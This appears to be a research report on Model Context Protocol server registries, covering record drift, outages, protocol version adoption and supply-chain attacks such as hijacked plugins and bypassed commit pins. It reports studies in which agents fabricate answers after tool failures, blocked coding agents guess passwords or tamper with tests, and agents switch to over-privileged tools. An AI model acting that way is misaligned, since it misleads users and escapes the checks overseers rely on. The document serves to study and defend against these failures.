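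Some authors exposed their projects to tampering while still maintaining them. Entries on mcp.so can include sample settings to help users install a server, and Li and Gao found that some samples contained the author's GitHub credential. Anyone who copied the credential could add a harmful definition to a legitimate project. The change would come from the author's account, so even daily ownership checks by the registry would not detect it.

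The same weakness affects agent skills. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* refers to 925 skills hijacked through the repositories behind them, with 134,000 agents affected. These are AIR's own figures. Skills aren't MCP servers, but both often depend on a GitHub account that the user never checks again.

Pinning to a commit ought to protect users after a change of owner, since a new owner can add code but can't alter an old commit without changing its hash. In September 2026, however, AIR reported that four widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the commit that a marketplace had approved for a plugin but never checked that they had received it. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a repository's owner could therefore replace a pinned plugin with malicious code without the user clicking on anything. The marketplace's record would still show the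 approved commit.

AIR sells its own marketplace and states that its customers were safe. It also acknowledges that no marketplace can fully solve the problem, because the agent itself has to compare the code it received with the code it requested. Users had to update the agent to get that check, and a frozen installation would not receive that kind of fix.

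## How often do tools change under the same name?

About 12% of the server records in the official MCP registry change within a month, while three quarters stayed the same for three months in 2026. A small group of servers makes most of the changes. The figures cover only these records, which give a server's purpose and location. A tool can change while its server's record stays the same, so the figures don't measure how often tools themselves change.

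### How the registry stores a change

A publisher can't edit a record after submitting it to the official Model Context Protocol registry. Even a small correction requires a new version of the record, with its own version number, under the same server name.

Suppose the railway lists its server in January with the description "Book train tickets", a package name and a web address. In March it publishes a version with a new description, and in June another with an address at a different hosting company. The registry then holds three records for one server. In *MCP Registry Census*, Sinha (2026) counted 84,241 records for 25,423 servers on 28 August 2026, an average of 3.3 each. One server had 1,175. If each record is mistaken for a separate server, 75% of the registry appears to share a description with another entry, when the correct figure is under 4%.

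### What changed between versions

Kraishan's August 2026 census, which included the scan that found no overt tool poisoning, covered 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records from the registry's first eleven months. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the description, packages and remote addresses of each version with those of the next.

Kraishan calls a change silent drift when a server's description or destination changes but its identifiers stay the same. Adding or withdrawing a package or address counts separately. A server can appear in several rows of the table.

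| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Silent drift of any kind | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description reworded | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another hostname | 370 | 4.2% |

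The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds. About nine in ten of the servers with silent drift had a reworded description, which the registry limits to 100 characters. Kraishan's method counts every rewording as silent drift, so a corrected spelling mistake presumably counts as much as a new purpose. The changes are silent because nothing alerts the people who use the server, but anyone can find them by comparing the versions in the registry.

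### Servers that moved to another address

The 370 moves matter more, because a server at a new hostname may run on someone else's machine. The registry guide *Remote Servers* recommends identifying a server by its name and version, not by its address, so a server that moves keeps its identity.

When the railway's server name points to a new machine, an application that saved the old address in its settings keeps calling the old machine. An agent that looks up the server by name for each task goes to the new one, with no sign that the destination has changed. Dynamic discovery keeps the agent from calling a dead address, but it also sends the agent to the new address if that address has been hijacked.

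Kraishan considers most of the 370 moves routine and doesn't claim that any were malicious. A supplier that switches hosting companies has to change its address, but a takeover would look the same in the registry.

The 4.2% probably understates how often remote servers change address, because the 8,900 servers include local ones, which have no address to change. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that about 55% of the registry's servers declared a remote address on 22 August. If the same share applies to the 8,900, nearly 8% of those with a remote address changed it.

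Few remote servers change address in any one month. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked the records of a random sample of 1,000 remote servers on 24 October 2026 and again a month later. Of the 991 whose history they could still retrieve, six (0.6%) listed a different address. Three of the six belonged to one publisher, and another had only gained a parameter at the end of its address.

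### Is drift a sign of weak security?

Servers with silent drift had security problems more often. Kraishan had code for 6,699 of the servers with several versions. Among these, the odds of a high-severity finding, such as a server that accepts connections without a login, were 2.96 times as high for servers with silent drift as for the others.

Odds are the ratio of servers with a serious finding to servers without one. If 10% of the steady servers had a serious finding, their odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 2.96 gives about 1 to 3, so about 25% of the drifting servers would have one.

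The 95% interval runs from 2.56 to 3.42, so chance is unlikely to explain the link, but this is only a correlation. Kraishan interprets both drift and security flaws as signs of immature development. The size and age of a project could also explain part of the link. In a separate analysis, Kraishan found more serious problems in larger and older projects, and the comparison of drifting with steady servers doesn't adjust for size or age. Older projects have also had more time to publish new versions.

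The findings are also automated scanner alerts, and only 56% of those that Kraishan checked by hand were correct. Silent drift may be a reasonable way to decide which servers to inspect first, since anyone can look it up without the source code, but it is weak evidence against any particular server.

### How quickly records change

Kraishan's percentages don't show how fast servers change, because some servers had eleven months to change and others had a few days. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured the speed of change directly by reconstructing 120 snapshots of the official registry between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Over those 89 days, the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. For each record, Bharti's software computed a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record does.

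Bharti then took the servers listed on a given day and followed them for 30 days. On average, 11.9% of their records changed. Three groups whose 30-day periods didn't overlap had similar rates (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%), and the rate barely changed while the registry quadrupled in size, so the figure is reliable for the official registry in that period. Descriptions changed much less often, at 3.3% in 30 days.

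Most servers never changed at all. This table covers the 18,748 servers that appeared in enough snapshots for Bharti to follow them:

| Changes in the whole period | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,096 | 75.2% |
| 1 | 2,183 | 11.6% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,594 | 8.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 525 | 2.8% |
| 10 or more | 350 | 1.9% |

The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes, and the most active 1% accounted for 27%. Ten publishers made 18% of the changes.

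New servers change most often. In a group that Bharti followed from its first week in the registry to its tenth, the rate fell from 20 to 7 changes per 1,000 servers per day. In Kraishan's census, half of the servers that changed at all first did so on the day they appeared, and three quarters within a week.

Kraishan concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. This seems too strong, because the count presumably starts when the publisher first lists the server, and most people install it later, after the period when it changes most often. The conclusion fits better for an agent that picks newly listed servers from a search. There are many such servers, since the registry held 49,562 entries by 24 October 2026, more than twice as many as in Kraishan's census.

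Bharti also counted 778 cases in which a server disappeared from one snapshot and returned in a later one. In 43 of them, the record had changed in the meantime. Brief technical faults probably caused most of these gaps. To bring back a missing name, a stranger would first need control of the GitHub account or web domain it belongs to.

### Why a daily rate gives the wrong answer

On a typical day in Bharti's data, 1.465% of servers changed. It is tempting to convert this into a monthly figure by assuming that each server has the same small chance of changing every day. The chance that a server gets through one day unchanged is then 1 − 0.01465, and the share that has changed after 30 days is:

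1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 0.358, or 35.8%

The measured share was 11.9%, only a third of that.

The formula fails because the same servers keep changing. At 14.65 changes a day, a group of 1,000 servers would have about 440 changes in a month. If those changes fell on servers at random, they would reach about 358 different servers, but at the measured rate they reach only 119. In the full data, 15,805 changes came from 4,652 servers, an average of 3.4 each. New servers probably widen the gap too. Their frequent changes raise the daily rate, but Bharti's 30-day groups exclude any server that arrived after the first day.

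The formula's error grows with time. After 89 days, it predicts that 73% of servers will have changed, but the measured share was 19%, based only on servers listed early in the period. A company that relied on the formula would expect half of its approved records to be out of date after 47 days, but in Bharti's data only 16% had changed after 60 days.

Publication dates can mislead in a similar way. About 37% of the registry's servers had a current version less than 30 days old, but many of those servers were themselves new, so a recent date doesn't necessarily mean that a tool changed after someone approved it.

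### Do the two studies agree?

Kraishan found that half of servers had changed, and Bharti that a quarter had. Most of the difference comes from the servers they counted. Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out the 12,743 servers with only one version, which by definition had never changed their record. Including them gives:

4,547 / 21,643 ≈ 0.21, or 21%

This is close to the 24.8% of servers that changed in Bharti's data, though the match is partly luck. Kraishan's servers had up to eleven months to change, compared with at most 89 days for Bharti's, which should make Kraishan's figure higher. But Kraishan checked only three fields, whereas Bharti counted a change anywhere in the record, apparently including a new version number alone. About 41% of the servers in Kraishan's census had more than one published version, which means that many had updates that didn't change any of the three fields.

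Both studies suggest that most records are stable and a minority change often. Bharti's 30-day figure is better for estimating how soon an approved record will go out of date, because it comes from tracking a fixed group of servers for a fixed time.

### What this means for an agent with ten servers

An agent that depends on several servers is much more likely to encounter a change than one that uses a single server. If each record has an 11.9% chance of changing in a month, it has an 88.1% chance of staying the same. For ten servers, the chance that at least one record changes is:

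1 − 0.881¹⁰ ≈ 0.72, or 72%

The same calculation for descriptions alone, at 3.3% each, gives about 29%.

This assumes that the ten servers are a random sample of the registry, but a real agent uses servers that work. In Afsar's random sample of 400 servers that run locally from npm packages, only 49% started and responded without repairs or login details. Working servers may well change more often than the rest, because somebody is maintaining them, but neither study measured this.

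The calculation also assumes that the servers change independently, but servers from one publisher often change together. In the month-long sample of remote servers, Wang and colleagues saw 27 add support for the protocol's July revision, and 16 of those were under a single web domain. If an agent's ten servers share publishers, the chance that at least one changes is below 72%, but several are more likely to change at once. The chance of a change is higher for an agent that has just added newly listed servers, because new servers change most.

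Even with these reservations, anyone who runs an agent with ten servers should expect at least one record to change in most months. Many of the changes will be trivial, such as a new version number, which counts toward the 72% just as a new address does.

### What the registry can't show

Neither study could detect a change to a tool. None of the 72,606 version records in Kraishan's census contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one.

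The description in the registry is also different from the one the model reads when it chooses a tool. The registry might describe the railway's server as "Book train tickets", while the server supplies the text for "book_train". The railway could reword that text, add a tool called "cancel_booking" or rewrite its code without changing its registry record. Bharti warns that tools may have changed on some of the three quarters of servers with stable records.

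Bharti's data offers indirect evidence, because the descriptions of 861 servers included a tool count. These counts rose 248 times and fell only 17 times, and one server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. Suppliers write the counts themselves and may forget to update them, but the upward trend is clear enough. Someone who approved a server in May might well have had more tools connected by July.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) sorts the changes that servers make to their tools into 18 patterns, from a reworded description to the removal of a tool. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a change that an agent could easily miss because both versions accept the same call. If an agent asks GitHub's MCP server to create a code repository and gives only a name, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. Version 0.22.2 of the database server DBHub accepted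 a call that could alter data even in read-only mode, but version 0.22.6 refuses it.

Both updates made the servers safer, but a user who went back to the older version would make them less safe again. The GitHub change appears in the tool's definition, but the DBHub change is in the code and left the input format unchanged, so comparing definitions wouldn't reveal it. In either case, the registry would show at most a new version number.

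A tool's responses can change even when its version doesn't. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test inputs to tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks. They pinned the version of every server, yet 7 of the 59 tools began to return different responses, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. The cause could be newer versions of the server's dependencies, as on the workstation that Corelight examined, or something outside the server that the tool relies on. The sample is small, but it shows that these changes happen during normal use.

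The true rate of tool change could therefore be higher or lower than 11.9%, because some records change while the tools stay the same, and vice versa. Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of measurement on one random sample of servers.

### Why rechecking the most changeable servers fails

Bharti found that rechecking only the few servers that make most of the changes misses most of the descriptions that need another look. A company that screens server descriptions for suspicious text might take this approach to avoid screening the whole registry again every week.

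Bharti ranked the servers by how often they had changed in the first 44 days of the data, selected the top 5%, and checked which servers changed afterwards. A second test used the first 60 days. The results for servers that were already listed when Bharti made the ranking were:

| Type of change used | Later changers caught, 44-day ranking | Later changers caught, 60-day ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the record | 26.0% | 29.4% |
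| Description only | 19.3% | 21.5% |

The top 5% of servers in the ranking included only about one in five of the servers whose tool descriptions later changed. That is about four times as many as a random 5% would include.

Servers that have reworded their description before are more likely to do so again. Among servers listed in both halves of the period, 13.8% of those that reworded their description in the first half did so again in the second, compared with 2.8% of the others. But few servers have such a history. After 44 days, the registry had 12,193 servers, and only 613 had changed their description during the test. Checking 5% of the registry means 609 checks, enough to cover nearly all of those 613. Further checks would only add servers with no past change to rank them by. Most of the servers that later reworded their description were doing so for the first time since the test began.

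About half of the servers that later changed their description also joined the registry after Bharti made the ranking, so it couldn't include them. Counting those servers, the 5% budget caught only about 9% to 12% of all the servers that changed their description.

Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description at screening, and rescreening the text as soon as the hash no longer matches. Comparing hashes takes very little compute. In July 2026, about 39 descriptions a day would have needed rescreening, whereas screening all 19,000 servers every week would have meant about 2,700 screenings a day. Bharti would also occasionally check the whole registry to cover new servers and anything the comparison missed.

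Bharti runs a commercial scanner that now works this way, and so has an interest in the recommendation, but the registry data behind it are public and others can repeat the test. Bharti also reports a problem with the scanner's own verdicts, though outsiders can't check this result. Of the 18,543 verdicts it published, 747 (4%) applied to descriptions that were no longer in the registry. About half of those were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had been reading an old copy of the registry. A company that screens a copied catalogue could easily have the same problem.

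## How often do tools stop working, and how do agents cope?

In a random sample of remote servers from the official MCP registry, 4% were unreachable in October 2026 and 12% a month later. Studies of other groups of servers report larger losses. Agents usually cope better with a clear error than with incomplete data and no error message, because they may mistake the data for a valid result. An agent that can search for tools could also replace a failed tool with one from a vendor nobody has reviewed, though no published experiment seems to have tested this.

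### Four measurements of lost servers

*MCPEvol-Bench*, the July 2026 study that sorted tool changes into 18 patterns, also tested remote servers on the Smithery platform every week for three months. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched the internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026. In October and November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether the servers in their random sample from the official registry still responded. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, looked up when developers had last updated the code instead of contacting the servers.

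| Study | Servers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCPEvol-Bench* | 1,869 remote servers on Smithery | 12 weeks | Working servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% |
| Padilla | 464 servers found on the open internet | 3 days | 41.6% vanished |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 remote servers from the official registry | 31 days | Unreachable servers rose from 40 to 119 |
| Guo and colleagues | 8,060 servers with public code | One snapshot | 21.9% had no update for over a year |

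Padilla's 41.6% can't be a general rate of loss. If servers kept vanishing at that pace, the share left after 30 days would be:

(1 − 0.416)¹⁰ ≈ 0.005, or one server in 200

Padilla's search found many servers that their owners never meant to keep running, such as previews of unfinished projects, programs on developers' laptops, and copies that automated tests create and delete. A server also counted as gone if it was absent from a single scan, so some of the 193 missing servers may only have been restarting. The servers that Padilla rated most dangerous were less likely to vanish (9 of 41, or 22%).

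More than a quarter of the servers in the Smithery figures were already failing in the first week, although people had published them for others to use. By the twelfth week, the number working had fallen by another 28%. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error" responses, which they blame on updates that left parts of a server incompatible. A machine has to be running to send either response, so some of these servers may have needed only a small repair. "Bad Request" could also mean that Smithery had changed what a request must contain and the test was out of date.

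Wang and colleagues' sample is the best guide to the official registry because they drew it at random and kept every server in the count. But 47 of the 119 unreachable servers were on one host, where encrypted connections failed on the day of the second check. Excluding that host, the number of unreachable servers rose from 40 to 72.

Comparing the two checks helps separate short outages from lasting losses. Of the 40 servers that were unreachable in October, 34 were still unreachable in November, so most of those are probably gone for good. The 47 on the failed host may well return together once somebody fixes it. Of the other 913 servers that responded in October, 38 (4.2%) were unreachable in November. Two checks aren't enough to tell which of those 38 were briefly down and which had shut down, but a third, which Wang and colleagues plan for around 24 December, should help.

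For an agent with ten servers, a 4.2% chance for each gives a 35% chance that at least one is unreachable a month later:

1 − 0.958¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Like the estimate for changed records, this one assumes a random set of servers that fail independently, but the 47 servers on one host did not fail independently.

The registry gives little warning when a server becomes unavailable. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 86 servers that had returned their protocol version in October no longer did so in November, mostly because they were unreachable. The registry still listed the same address for 78 of them. Three others had moved, and their old addresses returned login errors.

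The 21.9% from Guo and colleagues measures maintenance, which is a poor guide to whether a server works, since a server can run for years without an update or go down while its project is active. The figure is also hard to accept as it stands. The data were collected between July and September 2025, when MCP was less than a year old, so any project with no update for over a year must have been last updated before the protocol's release. Marketplaces may have listed older programs as MCP servers, or some of the dates may be wrong. A better sign of abandonment is that the researchers discarded 8,890 of 16,950 server entries, over half, because they were placeholders, inactive copies or projects without runnable code.

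### Servers left behind by a new protocol version

A server can also run perfectly well and still be out of reach for a client that uses a different version of MCP. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake, and most servers have yet to adopt it. In late November, Wang and colleagues could see which versions 549 of their 1,000 servers supported:

| Protocol version the server answered | Servers | Share |
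|---|---|---|
| Old only | 400 | 72.9% |
| Both | 123 | 22.4% |
| New only | 26 | 4.7% |

Many of the remaining servers required a login, so their versions are unknown. Allowing for servers that share a web domain, the 95% interval for the proportion of servers that support only old versions is 59% to 82%.

A client that supports only the new version can't connect to the 400 servers that support only the old one, while a client that supports only the old version can't connect to 26 servers. A client that tries the new version and falls back to the handshake can reach both groups. Whether a user loses tools therefore depends on how long the client's maker keeps the old code. The specification sets no date for retiring the old versions, and Wang and colleagues advise clients to keep supporting them.

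Servers adopted the new version more slowly than the headline figures suggest. The share of servers that supported only the old version fell from 79.7% in October to 72.9% in November, partly because the failed host mostly held such servers. Without that host, the October share was 78.1%. Of the 422 old-only servers that researchers could observe in both months, only 27 had added the new version. That count may be too high because 17 of the 27 had demanded a login when researchers tried the new version in October, and may already have supported it. Excluding every server that demanded a login in that test, 10 of 386 added the new version, or 2.6% in a month.

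In an earlier count, which Wang and colleagues credit to Sunkavalli, 3 of 188 servers used the new version about four weeks after its release. The two samples aren't directly comparable because many servers in the later one didn't exist during the earlier count.

### How agents perform after a tool changes

A tool can keep responding and still become harder for an agent to use. *MCPEvol-Bench* traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, the servers had modified 32.5% of their original tools and dropped another 22.1%, a total of 54.6%. Unlike the registry records, these figures show changes to the tools themselves, but they cover each server's whole history, so they don't give a monthly rate.

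To see how agents cope, the researchers selected 123 servers with 1,272 tools and had a language model write 201 tasks for them. The average task took about four calls and four servers. Old versions of real servers often no longer run, so the researchers simulated updates by having Claude Opus 4.5 edit the servers' code. Each round made one change, chosen from 11 kinds such as adding a tool, rewording a description or removing an input field. Each edit had to keep the original functions working.

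Twelve models attempted the tasks on the original servers, and on the servers as they stood after three rounds of changes and after five. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 on how fully it completed the task.

| Model | Original servers | After five changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
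| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

The percentages are falls in an average score, so a 14% fall doesn't mean that 14% more tasks failed. All these models now have successors, and the gap between Sonnet and Opus suggests that the size of the fall depends a good deal on the model.

Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average. Combining tools lowered them by 0.90 points and rewording a tool's description by 0.81. Replacing a tool, removing one or removing an input field made almost no difference. The result for removals is a poor guide to what happens when a vendor shuts down, because the simulated updates removed redundant tools and kept each server's main functions, whereas a shutdown would leave an agent unable to book a train if it had no other booking tool.

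In one task, similar to the trip to Leeds, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai using a ticket tool that accepted either a place name or a station code. On the original server, the agent searched by city and found all the trains. An update then added a note to the input field's description saying that another tool could look up the codes. The agent looked them up and searched only one station in each city. Every tool worked, but the agent's score fell from full marks to 5.

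This was typical of the errors in the wider test. Among the three strongest models, mistakes in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about a third, but malformed calls and unsuitable tool choices didn't increase significantly.

The researchers conclude that updates disrupt workflows that used to be stable. But the agents appear to have started each attempt with no memory of the earlier version, so they had no established workflow to disrupt. The tasks may simply suit the original servers, since the researchers wrote and checked them there. A second test, with real old versions of 50 servers, also fits this explanation. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the old ones. The researchers treat this as confirmation that real updates cause the same problem, but the agent did better on the updated versions.

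Both results fit the simpler explanation that agents do best with the tool version their task was written for. That still matters to a company whose standing instructions assume a particular version, but it makes the results weaker evidence that updates in general make agents worse.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 extra software modules on the changed servers. Of the 0.99 points the model had lost, a memory module recovered 0.47, a self-review module 0.36, and a planning module 0.28. The researchers didn't test the modules on the original servers, so the modules may help on any server, changed or not. They also fixed which servers each task used, so no agent could search for a better one.

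### Failures that arrive without an error

An agent can react to a visible error, but some failures don't produce one. A tool can return a wrong or incomplete result that looks normal, or a job can finish without having done its work. *MCP Servers Change Under You* (Dubey, 12 October 2026) describes a daily job at a web agency that was supposed to schedule social media posts through Buffer. The job started from a folder in which the agent's software didn't load the Buffer server, and later the login also expired. The job did nothing useful, but the session ended normally, so nobody received an alert.

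At the same agency, about two dozen tools from a help-desk server went missing because the model provider's system rejected their input formats, which listed a required field twice. Dubey attributes the problems to gaps in how the agency connected and monitored the products, not to the vendors. The agency's experience shows that a completed run is poor evidence that the task was done, though one case can't establish how common such failures are.

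In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model reports that a tool has returned nothing usable. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as an account balance or a flight's status, and made every lookup fail. In their main analysis of 688 questions, 14.1% of the model's answers either presented a value that the tool hadn't supplied or gave a false reason for not answering, such as a company policy.

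Whether the model answered honestly depended almost entirely on the tool reporting the failure. The model was honest every time the tool returned the status "error". When the tool returned "ok" with unusable data, the rate of dishonest answers ranged from 3.5% for tool replies cut off before the value to 45.3% for values replaced by "[REDACTED]". The study counts repeating the unusable text as a dishonest answer, so some of that 45.3% may be answers that a user would recognise as broken.

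In MCP, the server's author decides whether to mark a failed call as an error. If the server instead returns "ok" with an empty field, the agent is more likely to give a false answer, even if the user has chosen a good model. The agent's framework may not help much either, since none of the nine that Sethi and colleagues examined told the model what to do when a tool fails.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied longer jobs in which the agent could often find another way to the answer. They set 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Four models (two versions of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) made 2,100 attempts in total.

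| Fault | Correct answer | False answer | Admitted failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one attempt, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The sum was right for the rows it had received, which makes the mistake hard to catch.

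The tasks with missing data might simply have been harder, so Kaynar and colleagues also varied the tool's reply while keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of attempts when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal. DeepSeek-V4 was the most reliable model overall, with 5.5% false answers, but its rate rose to 27.2% when part of the data was missing.

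Incomplete replies were the least harmful of the unsignalled failures in Sethi and colleagues' study, but the most harmful fault in Kaynar and colleagues' study. The results probably differ because different information was missing. In Sethi and colleagues' study, the reply stopped before the requested value and left an obvious gap, while in Kaynar and colleagues' study, enough data arrived to calculate a plausible total.

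An agent has to notice that data is missing before it can report it, which would also explain why instructions helped more in one study than in the other. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence that made the model write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. False answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but stayed at about 40% when only part of the data was available.

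Kaynar and colleagues had somewhat more success when they added a second model to watch the agent and code to check whether the figures in an answer had come from a tool. Correct answers rose to 56.3% and false ones fell to 10.8%. With partial data, false answers fell only to 32.1%, because the figures in them matched what the tools had returned. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which covers 15,456 test cases, also found that agents that scored well under normal conditions did much worse when tool outputs were corrupted.

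### Retrying, stopping and switching

An agent that notices a failure can try again, stop and report it, or use another tool. Trying again makes sense after a timeout, but if the first call went through and only the confirmation was lost, the agent might repeat the action, such as by buying a second ticket. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking whether the action had taken effect before retrying reduced this repetition.

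An agent should stop when it has no acceptable way to continue. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, requires an agent in that position to report the failure or mark the affected parts of its answer as unreliable. An agent doesn't pass if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), blocked coding agents sometimes guessed passwords or tampered with tests. Giving them a way to report that they were stuck largely prevented this.

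Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, created separate situations where an agent should retry, switch or stop. They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly in customer service, and gave most calls a 40% chance of failing or returning bad data, up to a limit for each task. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. The test was deliberately severe, but *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) found that rejecting even 10% of calls at random noticeably lowered performance.

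Switching tools can save many tasks from failure when someone has prepared alternatives. A small model, Qwen3-4B, completed 64.3% of a set of retail tasks with working tools but only 20.1% with faulty ones. That rose to 36.9% when Chen and colleagues gave it notes on which tools could replace each other, when to retry and when to give up, and to 43.6% when they also gave it five more substitute tools.

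That study scored agents only on tasks they could still complete, because the underlying tests give no credit for stopping when a task is impossible. The researchers also chose not to reward stopping when they trained a model, since the model might have learned to give up too early. That concern is reasonable, but a developer who picks agents by these scores could end up with ones that keep looking for another way to complete an impossible task.

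### When an outage leads to a new supplier

After a failure, agents often switch to a tool with more power than the task needs. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested eight models on 544 scenarios from an earlier benchmark, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three with more power, and any of the six can do the job. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

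In one scenario, an agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's personnel system. If the ordinary tool is briefly unavailable, the agent could retry it a moment later or use a tool that writes directly to the database and bypasses the usual checks. One remedy was to label each tool's level of access and tell the model to use the least powerful one that would work. In the configuration with the best results, this raised the share of scenarios the model completed without using a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

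An instruction alone may achieve less. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which used the same benchmark, the untrained model chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in 45.2% of cases by default and in 41.2% when prompted about privileges.

In these experiments, the researchers supplied every tool beforehand. An agent with dynamic discovery can also look for a replacement when a tool fails. Suppose the railway's server stops answering. An agent with a fixed list of tools would return an error message. An agent with dynamic discovery might instead search a catalogue for "train tickets", add the top result and send that server the traveller's name, journey and payment details. The user approved the railway's server months ago but has never heard of the replacement.

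This sequence is an inference, since none of these studies tested it from start to finish, but there is evidence for the separate steps. Parkinson and colleagues found that agents switch tools after a failure. Docker's gateway lets an agent find and add a server during a task. Earlier experiments showed that a supplier can raise its tool's rank in search results, and make a model more likely to choose it, by rewriting the tool's description. The evidence does not include a measurement of how often an agent that loses a tool looks for an unfamiliar supplier instead of retrying or stopping.

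The risk may be small for many current agents because they cannot add servers. For others, approval prompts or a curated catalogue would limit it. The risk is greatest for an agent that works unattended, searches an open registry and can use a server without logging in.

Outages could also help attackers. An attacker normally has to draw users away from a working tool, but after an outage a harmful server only has to be the next one that responds. The registry still lists many servers that have stopped responding, so an agent that tries the search results in order may get no response from several before it settles on the attacker's. When a shared host fails, as one did for 47 servers in Wang and colleagues' sample, many agents may look for substitutes at the same time. An attacker who can overload the railway's server could also choose when the outage happens.

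An agent that switches to an honest substitute may also buy the same journey twice, if the railway's server sold the ticket but failed before confirming the sale. Checking with the new supplier wouldn't reveal the first ticket, because the record of that sale is on the failed server.

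## What happens when a vendor withdraws a service or refuses access?

When a vendor shuts down a hosted service, every request to it fails, and many developers replace it only afterwards. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, estimates that 82% of moves away from retired language models came after the shutdown date. Far more developers moved before the shutdown when they had a year's notice, but it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the notice. Vendors can also refuse access to a service that still runs for others, because of a commercial dispute or because two login systems are incompatible.

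### Why users can't keep an old copy

When a software library's maintainers deprecate a function, they mark it for removal and advise developers to use something else. The function normally keeps working for at least one more release, and developers who aren't ready to switch can pin the old release. Many never react. Kim cites earlier research in which Java developers left most of their uses of deprecated functions in place. Their programs kept running because the old code was still on their machines.

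A hosted service runs on the vendor's servers, so developers have no copy to keep using when it closes. If a railway announces in March that it will close its ticket server on 1 June, agents can't book trains through that server from that date, whatever version their developers have pinned. The vendor decides how much notice to give, and small MCP servers often disappear without any.

The best evidence on withdrawal concerns models rather than tools, because model providers publish their shutdown dates. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google names an earliest possible shutdown date when it releases a model and fixes the exact date later. An agent depends on its model even more than on any one tool, since without the model it can't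 book a train even if the railway's server is working.

### How late do developers move?

Kim searched GitHub for commits, from 2024 to September 2026, in which developers moved away from models or services that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had marked for retirement. The search returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, and Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. Of those, 3,933 involved services that had already shut down, so Kim could check whether each move came before or after the shutdown.

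In the raw data, 72% of the commits that software identified as moves away from a retired model came after the model's shutdown date. Two people read a sample of 300 of these commits and agreed that only 62% were real moves. Many of the others just updated a list of models. These false matches were more common before the shutdown dates, so correcting for them raised the share made after shutdown to 82%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 84%.

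The median move, counting those made before the shutdown, came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the moves made after the shutdown, 27% came within a month and 55% within three months, so the typical late developer took well over a month.

Popular projects moved no earlier than obscure ones. Experience didn't seem to help much either. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of moves were late, both at the first retirement and at later ones. With so few projects, Kim can rule out only a large improvement.

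### Does late mean broken?

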